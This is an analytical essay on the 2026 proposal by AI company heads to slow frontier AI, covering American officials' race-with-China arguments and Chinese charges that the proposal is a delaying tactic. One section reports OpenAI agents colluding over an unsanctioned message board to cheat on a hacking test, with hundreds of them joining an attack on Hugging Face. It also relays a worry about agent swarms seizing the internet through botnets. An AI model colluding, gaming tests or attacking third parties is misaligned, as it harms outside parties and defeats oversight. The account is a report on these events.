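# Why the United States and China reject slowing AI, and why their reasons differ

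## The September 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to advance its most capable systems more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him the same day. The three companies build most of the advanced models with which the United States is competing against China, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Neither government welcomed the idea. Within two days President Donald Trump had said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. In Beijing, the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and a state newspaper described the essay as containment in disguise, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

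The idea had been circulating among the companies' staff since at least the summer. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement dated July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing progress. They wanted the option of a slowdown but did not ask for one. A few days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times's *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Altman was already telling OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

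### Pacing and pausing

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models become more capable, without stopping training, so that safety work can keep up. In a pause, or moratorium, developers halt frontier training or development altogether for some period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explicitly calls for pacing rather than a pause. Companies would keep training models but take "adequate time" to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

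Suppose a company releases a markedly stronger model every three months, in March, June, September and December. A six-month pause starting in January would eliminate the first two releases, and the company would then return to its old schedule. A pacing rule that added three months of safety work and outside checks to every model would also leave two releases that year, in June and December. But the pacing rule would double the time each model gets before release and keep the schedule slower the following year, while models released after the pause would get no more scrutiny than before.

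Pacing restricts a company less than a halt does, but it is probably harder to police. Someone who can see the company's internal work has to judge whether it has taken enough time over a frontier model, rather than simply check whether it is training one. Much of Amodei's plan follows from that difficulty.

The best-known earlier proposal called for a pause in the strict sense. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped such training.

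Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra months. Models then could not act coherently in the world on their own and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent that time on alignment.

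### Why Amodei changed his mind

Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work to build their successors. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason, and that the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He wants companies to pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

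Outsiders have trouble testing this claim because the acceleration happens inside the companies, and the essay's evidence for it is what Anthropic, OpenAI and others have published about themselves. The employees who signed the July statement were more cautious. They said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Still, Amodei is not the only insider to raise concerns. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in the week before the essay that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed.

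The other development was an attack in July by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large number of agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack, which grew out of the cheating. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing this, Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company first treated the episode as a security problem. It later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks,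 and it ranks the attack as the most severe activity of this kind it has identified from its models.

The factual record is fairly good but limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt was on loan from another such group, Redwood Research. OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so readers depend on the company's own report for what came before and after.

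Amodei's argument from that record is more speculative. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have been catastrophic. His "worry" is that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Some newspapers reported this worry as a prediction. The worry depends on capabilities continuing to rise at the summer's rate while alignment stays roughly where it was, and the July incident is evidence for neither. The incident does matter for the design of any remedy, because it shows that a safety check at release would have come too late. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

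### The three steps

Amodei proposes three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order.

The first is embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside body such as METR continuing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process that produces them. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank to work alongside its staff. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version gives the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish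 what they find.

Embedded evaluators do not slow AI development by themselves. Amodei regards them as the step that makes any later promise about pace verifiable. The limits come in his second step, democratic coordination, in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust rules, so Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver under which governments would permit the companies' safety discussions without having to join them. The Business Times, in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026), said it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would agree. An American waiver would also cover only part of the democratic world. The European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in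 2004, as Constantin points out, and the only soft safe harbour it has since created for standards agreed among competitors concerns sustainability.

The third step, global coordination, is the least developed. The United States and other democratic governments would try, "to the extent this is possible", to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, which in practice means China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

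### The lead over China as a limit

Amodei would let the first two steps go ahead before the third, but he limits how much American companies should slow down. In a passage that Shultz quotes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), Amodei says that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that these companies hold over authoritarian regimes. If they slow more than that, he argues, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He says that he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and he gives two reasons, which Bauschard reproduces in *The Race to What?* (2026). The first is that the Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. The second is that, even if the projects escaped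 those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

The cap limits the total slowdown to the length of the American lead. If American models were six months ahead, American companies acting alone could give up six months in total, and after that they would have to match the pace of their Chinese rivals. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for therefore requires either a lead that long or that China slow down too. It also requires some agreement on what the lead is. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that the essay never specifies which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much or for how long.

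This helps explain why an essay about safety contains trade and security demands. Amodei pressed Washington to keep limiting exports of cutting-edge AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also called for action against "unauthorized distillation", the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs to catch up cheaply, and for tighter security at AI companies. Each of these measures would protect or lengthen the American lead, and so give American companies more time to spend on safety without losing it. The demands also gave Beijing its main reason to object, and the third step requires Beijing's cooperation.

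### What the other laboratory heads endorsed

Altman went furthest, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and adding that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks. He called giving evaluators employee-like access a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he also accepted that shifting attention to safety would have downsides, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

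The others offered less. Musk backed the call, according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026) and other reports that day, but he posted only three words, "Dario is right", with no commitment on behalf of xAI. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and chief scientist at its parent company Alphabet, said that "the direction is correct" and that the details "need working through". Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement, Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

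The companies shared only a general aim, except that Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed on the first of the three steps. None of the reported statements by Altman, Musk or Hassabis includes a limit on the rate of progress, a date, or a model to hold back, and none adopts Amodei's terms for dealing with China. The endorsements therefore do not amount to an agreement among the companies to slow down.

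Even on the firmest of these promises, OpenAI has delivered somewhat less than it pledged. In November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He also reported that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a separate White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge.

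### Timeline, September to December 2026

- 12 September: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Altman, Musk and Hassabis voice support.
- 13 September: Trump tells reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc has the remarks).
- 13 September: The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, attacks the essay as a "Cold War playbook", as The Straits Times reports in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).
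- 14 September: Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, criticises "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", The News International reports.
- 14 September: Trump dismisses the alarm as "a hoax" in a call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Garekar.
- 24 September: Date set for Trump's meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, with AI governance expected on the agenda.
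- 16 November: OpenAI signs its agreements with four outside assessors.
- November: Amodei proposes principles for AI legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).
- 2 December: Mowshowitz publishes a detailed review of those principles, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

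## The American argument from leadership over China

American officials refused a slowdown mainly because of China. None of them set out the argument in full, but their statements in September 2026 amount to four premises:

1. The United States leads China in AI.
2. Slowing down would forfeit that lead.
3. Coming second would be gravely costly.
4. Winning would itself help to manage the risks of AI.

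Someone who accepts all four claims should oppose slowing down even if they take the dangers of AI seriously. A country that slowed would expose itself to China and lose its best means of managing the technology. But not all the officials took the dangers seriously, and they disagreed about whether an American lead is a reason to talk to Beijing.

### What Trump, Johnson and Bessent said

Trump first responded to the proposal on Sunday 13 September, when a reporter at the Irish Open in Doonbeg asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said "we can put guardrails" but proposed none, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Superville and Tang reported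 in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) that he also said winning would help to address the risks, but he did not explain how.

On Monday he went further in posts on Truth Social. He called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "a HOAX" and likened it to warnings about climate change, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* quotes him as saying that there is a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He said AI needs no guardrails beyond existing law and a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also wrote that Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but Trump did not say where Xi had announced it, as Stan points out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says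 of AI safety fears* (2026).

In the posts, Trump was also responding to a domestic dispute over data centres. He called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and warned Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose". He had reason to be concerned, since 61% of Americans, and 54% of Republicans, oppose a new data centre in their own community, according to a University of Pennsylvania poll cited in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026). Trump treated these local objections and the laboratory heads' worries about their own models as parts of a single campaign that helps China. The two issues are largely separate, because a country could build data centres quickly and still spend longer testing the models that run in them.

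House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, took the dangers more seriously. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", and he proposed one big meeting with industry leaders. But he opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and he told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He would rather have the companies take the lead in making AI safer, NPR reported, although the heads of several of them had just said that they could not do it alone.

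Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's AI talks with China, spoke most often, and his position is the hardest to summarise. On 15 September he testified to the House Financial Services Committee, where members of both parties raised worries about AI (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*). A week later he said that the government would not shield the laboratories from liability, telling them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). By early October he was criticising "alarmism" while conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*). Bessent wants the United States to stay ahead and its companies to answer for the damage they cause, whereas Trump,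 in his posts, demands only that the country stay ahead.

### An older doctrine

The administration had held this view for a year and a half. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won by building and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

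According to Garekar, Trump had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight and told his agencies to write a plan for sustaining American dominance. The White House published the plan in July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It opens by describing a race for global dominance, which it says matters because the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

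In 2025 this doctrine protected American companies from regulators at home and in Europe. In September 2026 officials used it to respond to the companies' own calls to slow down. It was less suited to that purpose, because the laboratory heads making those calls were the people best placed to know how the race was going. They know more about their own models than about Chinese military power, so their view does not settle whether the United States can safely slow down. But officials could no longer claim that these calls came from people who do not understand the technology.

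### How far ahead the United States is

On 26 September Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Ten days earlier, Bessent had claimed only that the country "remains the leader". The published measures fit Bessent's wording better, since they show the best American models ahead by months rather than years, but they count quite different things.

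The smallest figure comes from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The scores come from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Models gain and lose points much as chess players do. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so the difference in points is more informative than the percentage. Top models had ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. By the standard formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−40/400)), users would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons if there were no ties.

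This figure compares the two countries directly, but it measures what users like, often on everyday requests that many models handle well. A model can be much better at finding software flaws or doing research while being only slightly more pleasant to talk to. The figure also dates from early 2026, and several generations of models have come out since.

Other researchers measure the gap in time. If a Chinese model scores 60 on a test in December and an American model first scored 60 in September, the American lead is three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. The research group Epoch AI found a wider gap of six to seven months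 in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

Raschka and Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. They did not compare countries, but most of the strongest American models are closed and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so their results give an upper limit on the national gap. China's best public model must be at least as good as Kimi. By Raschka's measure, the gap between the two countries' public models is therefore about three months at most, and it would be smaller if a Chinese company offered a closed model better than Kimi.

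China leads in open-weight models. Raschka estimated that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, and so about three months behind Kimi. Bessent appears to have had this weakness in mind when he told Congress that the United States needs more open-source AI to compete (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

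Epoch AI has also compared the two countries directly across many benchmarks, though less recently. *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023*, published in January 2026, found that the American lead had varied between four and fourteen months, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American. China may be catching up, but the difference between this seven-month average and Raschka's three months is weak evidence for it, because the two estimates use different tests and different sets of models.

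These figures leave out unreleased models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly with a research model that the company had never released, so the American lead may well be longer among unreleased models than among public ones. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and outsiders cannot measure either country's. Counting the lead in months can also mislead. If AI progress has sped up since the summer, as Amodei believes, a three-month lead now covers more progress than it did a year ago. The United States could be pulling further ahead in capability while its lead in months stays the same or shrinks.

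The American advantage in hardware is larger. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though he notes that counts vary with the definition. Data centres affect how many models a country can train and how widely it can run them, so their number is better evidence of how the lead may change than of its current size.

The United States does lead China, at least in the best publicly available models. A reasonable estimate of the lead is three to seven months, so "by a lot" is hard to justify unless the unreleased models are far better than the public ones.

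### Whether slowing down would forfeit the lead

Johnson warned about a moratorium, which Amodei had not asked for. Amodei also argues that, with his cap on the slowdown, American companies would not fall behind China even if China did not slow at all.

In practice the two sides disagree less than their public quarrel suggests. With a lead of three to seven months, the cap allows only a short slowdown, and companies that used all of it would end up level with their Chinese rivals. An official who thinks American security depends on being clearly ahead would reject that outcome too. The dispute is over how much of a lead the country needs to keep, and neither side has given a number.

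Trump's claim that the United States leads China by a lot weakens his case against slowing AI. A country with a large lead could spend a few extra months on safety work and still be ahead. The case against slowing is strongest when the lead is so small that a few months would lose it.

Some of his advisers also seemed relaxed about companies slowing down by themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" if their unreleased models were frightening enough, NPR reported. Bessent said that AI companies can "stop any time", according to KTRH's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026). These remarks are hard to reconcile with the argument that slowing down hands the race to China. Anthropic and OpenAI build many of the best American models, so a voluntary slowdown would reduce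 the country's lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. The officials may object only to a slowdown that the government organises, or they may doubt that the companies would go through with it.

If only the United States slowed, the speed at which its lead shrank would depend partly on how much Chinese firms learn from American models, and Bessent himself told Congress that they distil from closed ones. If China slowed at the same rate, the lead in months need not shrink. So the premise is most plausible for a long slowdown by the United States alone, which none of the laboratory heads proposed.

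### What coming second would cost

Bessent has made the most drastic claims about losing to China. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). He ranked it above safety problems and job losses, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), in *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026). *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him saying on 8 September, at an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart, that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. For example, he said a $1.5 trillion defence budget and a missile shield would not matter if China pulled away in AI, according to a Chinese-language report from Huaqiao Wang (华侨网), *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026).

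In his essay four days later, Amodei endorsed Bessent's view of the danger and gave AI-driven drones as his military example. The best-known advocate of slowing down and the administration's chief negotiator on AI therefore largely agree on what is at stake with China. Critics who call the pacing proposal naive about Beijing have misread it.

The economic case is easier to accept but supports a weaker conclusion. Bauschard, who is otherwise critical of the race, grants that a country that fails to build and use AI could lose productivity, market share, talent and influence. But those losses come mainly from failing to use the technology. A country whose best model arrives three months after its rival's can still use it in its factories and hospitals. It may lose some customers abroad, but that would not threaten its survival.

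The argument therefore depends mainly on the military case, which Bauschard thinks skips several steps. To field drones, a country with a better model still has to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers, maintain the supply chains and move the equipment to where the fighting is. He asks instead for a specific gap, such as a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure through their software, when American systems could not detect the attacks, counter them or recover. That would be a serious strategic advantage whether or not China also had the highest score on a general benchmark.

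One reply is that AI might speed up its own development so much that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. A country with vastly better AI could then design weapons, run factories and break into networks faster than its rival could respond, and the industrial steps on Bauschard's list would delay it much less. This is probably the best argument for Bessent's position, but it depends on recursive self-improvement going very far very fast, which nobody has yet seen.

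But under those conditions the leader also has the most reason to worry about its own systems. Bauschard notes that when Amodei writes about safety, he warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. This objection applies more strongly to the officials, who say less about control than Amodei does. If AI becomes powerful enough to make a $1.5 trillion defence budget irrelevant, a government that gets it first by hurrying may not be able to control it.

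A very large American lead could also be dangerous because it might provoke China. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, on how Beijing might react if it believed that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. China's leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This is speculation about Chinese intentions, but it is no more speculative than the claim that a Chinese lead would end in the domination of the democracies. A government that plans for that outcome should presumably also consider the risk of provoking China.

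### What would count as winning

Trump, Johnson and Bessent all talk about winning or losing a race, but none of them has said what would count as winning. Their statements fit at least three definitions of winning.

The Action Plan comes closest to defining winning, because it ties the benefits of winning to having the largest AI ecosystem. On that reading, the United States wins if most of the world's companies and governments build on American models and chips. Spending another three months on the safety of each frontier model would probably do limited harm to that goal. A free and capable Chinese model could do more harm, which helps explain why Bessent wants American open-source alternatives.

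Trump's remark in Doonbeg that he wants to "keep it that way" suggests a different goal, which is for the United States to always have the best models. This goal has no end point, so every slowdown puts the lead at risk, and no victory makes it safe to slow down. The lead could also be lost quickly. As Bauschard says, an American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October.

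The slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" makes most sense on a third reading, in which the first country to build an extraordinarily capable system gains a permanent advantage over its rivals. On this reading the race does have an end, and a few months could decide it. Officials who mean this need to say what the system could do and how they would keep control of it. Trump can hardly mean it when he also calls it a hoax that AI could become powerful enough to take over.

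The choice between these meanings affects whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead. Bauschard imagines that the United States has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem, while China has AI in more of its factories, vehicles and schools. The United States is then winning if the prize is the best model, but could well be losing if the prize is the largest ecosystem. Until officials choose, no measurement of the gap can show that the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead for safety.

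### Whether winning would make AI safer

Trump said on Sunday that winning would help address the risks of AI, and on Monday that the worst of those risks were a hoax. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and he has not explained how winning would make AI safer. Better versions of the argument exist elsewhere.

One argument for leadership is that a country that is ahead has time to test its models carefully, while a country that is behind will be tempted to skip steps. Amodei makes essentially this argument, and it is a good one, but it works only if the leader actually uses some of its lead for testing. It therefore supports a leader that keeps export controls and then slows down, but not one that refuses to slow down.

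The Action Plan offers another version of this argument. It expects the leading country to set global standards, so American rules could spread along with American technology, which would be an advantage if the rules were good. The plan also recommends research into how AI systems work and how to control them. But the administration has so far preferred few rules, and the United States cannot spread safety standards it has not adopted.

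Neither version of the argument shows that a lead makes a model behave well. OpenAI was ahead of Chinese developers when its agents attacked Hugging Face. If anything, the leading company runs into new kinds of failure first, before anyone knows how to prevent them.

Bessent makes a third version of the argument, based on bargaining power. According to Guancha, he said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States must therefore keep its lead. The two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI after Trump visited China in May. But a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave a different reason that month, saying that two major AI powers should work together to develop and govern the technology. China might want talks because it is behind, because it worries about accidents, or because it wants a say in the rules. Bessent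 was close to the negotiations and may be right about Beijing's motives, but he also has a strong interest in giving this explanation.

Even if he is right, a lead helps only a government willing to use it in negotiation. Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (2026) that on 16 September Bessent said the United States was open to "discussions on avoiding shared risks" with China, and to keeping the two countries' systems from splitting apart. He expected the talks to cover both open and closed models. On 26 September, just after his summit with Xi, Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, adding that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI.

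Trump may have meant sharing technology rather than warnings about accidents, in which case the two statements could be compatible. Bessent's position allows for agreements that reduce shared dangers without narrowing the American lead. He has not endorsed any limit on how fast frontier models improve.

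## The Chinese charge that slowing is a delaying tactic

Trump said that only China would be happy to see Americans turn against AI. Chinese commentators, however, called the proposal to slow AI a delaying tactic that American laboratory heads were using to hold China back rather than to reduce risk. News reports often attribute this charge to "Beijing", but Chinese officials said less than the commentators did, and one widely reported official remark was about a different subject.

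### What the foreign ministry said

At the foreign ministry's regular briefing on 14 September, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun about the call by Amodei, Altman and Musk for companies to slow down, and about Amodei's statement that a Chinese lead in AI would put American national security at risk. Wu and Cao (2026) recorded the exchange for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*. Guo replied that AI affects the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should help make it open, inclusive and beneficial. He added that "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that this served nobody's interests.

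Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), translates the phrase about threat narratives as "fear-mongering" and omits the reporter's point about a Chinese lead. English readers will probably conclude that Guo was dismissing the executives' warnings about AI. In the Chinese version, he could equally have been objecting to Amodei's portrayal of China as a threat, which was half of the question. The state-backed Global Times described the exchange both ways. On 16 September, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) said that Guo was responding to the "slow down" narrative. Two days later, the newspaper's investigation, *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), said that he was answering a question about the risk of a Chinese advantage.

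Guo did not say whether China would slow down. He named no executive, did not mention chips and did not accuse anyone of a delaying tactic. Some foreign reports added what he had left out. A news report excerpted in SEJ's *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026) says he accused the American executives directly. His tone was hostile, but his remarks were not a formal refusal of a joint slowdown, and nobody had formally offered China one.

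Chinese officials may still believe the charge privately. The technology research group Omdia thinks Beijing sees the calls as an attempt to secure an American advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, which summarises a Guardian report of 20 September. Similarly, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The News International that Beijing finds it ironic that Washington wants cooperation while restricting the computing power China would need. Both are outsiders' readings of Chinese motives. Lee also attributes to Washington a request that came from Amodei and that Trump had just rejected.

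### A commerce ministry statement about distillation

Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". A ministry spokesperson said something very close to this, but on 9 September, three days before Amodei published the essay.

The Chinese record, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), includes the question that prompted the remark. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had jointly accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The spokesperson called that notice further proof of technological hegemony. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported it the same way in the Global Times that evening.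 The confusion seems to come from a Global Times report of 14 September that covered both subjects. ChinaTechNews' summary of that report, *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), describes the ministry as answering the distillation allegations.

The words came from the ministry rather than a commentator, but they concern an act of the American government. Stan wrote that the ministry had treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. In fact it was replying to three federal agencies, and that difference affects how Beijing comes across.

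The statement is still the fullest official account of the grievance behind the charge. The spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson argued that Washington was tying the interests of particular companies to national security by issuing the notice through its security agencies. The spokesperson also complained about user agreements that exclude whole regions. The ministry named no company, but Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled firms from its models in September 2025. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a shorter English version, keeps the threat of "resolute countermeasures" and the offer of talks on an equal footing.

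The ministry is right that distillation is common. Companies routinely train small models on the outputs of their own larger ones, and anyone may train on the outputs of a model whose developer permits it. The American complaint is about distillation without permission. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories used thousands of fake accounts to collect its models' answers. The spokesperson called the American accusations baseless but did not address fake accounts.

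### What the commentators said

The charge comes from the Chinese state press. According to The Straits Times, a Global Times editorial on the essay said that Amodei's true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development" and to exclude China from global AI governance. The Global Times then quoted three experts to develop the theme in a report of 14 September. People's Daily Online republished the report as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

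Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, said Amodei admits that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models so that the American lead grows. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics specialist in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said companies gain from making AI look dangerous because governments then treat them as "strategic infrastructure". But Liu also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

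On 16 September Qi quoted three more critics. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the proposal a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, who works at a research institute under the commerce ministry, blamed zero-sum thinking, saying Americans expect any country that overtakes them to push them down because they would do the same themselves.

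These six people do not speak for the government, and their views are weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers believe. A state-backed newspaper chose them and quoted no Chinese expert who disagreed, and four of the six specialise in telecoms or trade. Still, readers can check Xiang's objection against the essay, regardless of who makes it.

### The charge as an argument

None of the commentators set out the whole argument, but together their remarks amount to this:

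1. The people asking for a slowdown are ahead.
2. They are also asking Washington to tighten controls on China's access to chips, remote computing and the outputs of American models.
3. They say openly that the American lead should survive.
4. A slowdown on those terms would therefore hold China back and preserve American primacy.

The fourth statement is about the effect of a slowdown. A critic who calls the slowdown a delaying tactic must also claim that this effect is its purpose. Someone could accept all four statements and still think Amodei is sincerely worried about AI.

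The first premise is true of the United States as a country and of Anthropic and OpenAI, though their lead is only a matter of months. Amodei's own essay supports the second and third. As Stan reported, Amodei wants Washington to bar sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, stop smugglers, and prevent Chinese companies from remotely using data centres in other countries. In a passage that People's Daily Online quotes, he wrote that these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years if the government and companies carried them out well. He also says that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

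Ma and Li did stretch the evidence in one respect, by attributing a single motive to "tech firms" and "tech giants". The demands about China are Amodei's, and Altman and Musk did not repeat them when they endorsed slowing down.

### How the chip controls work

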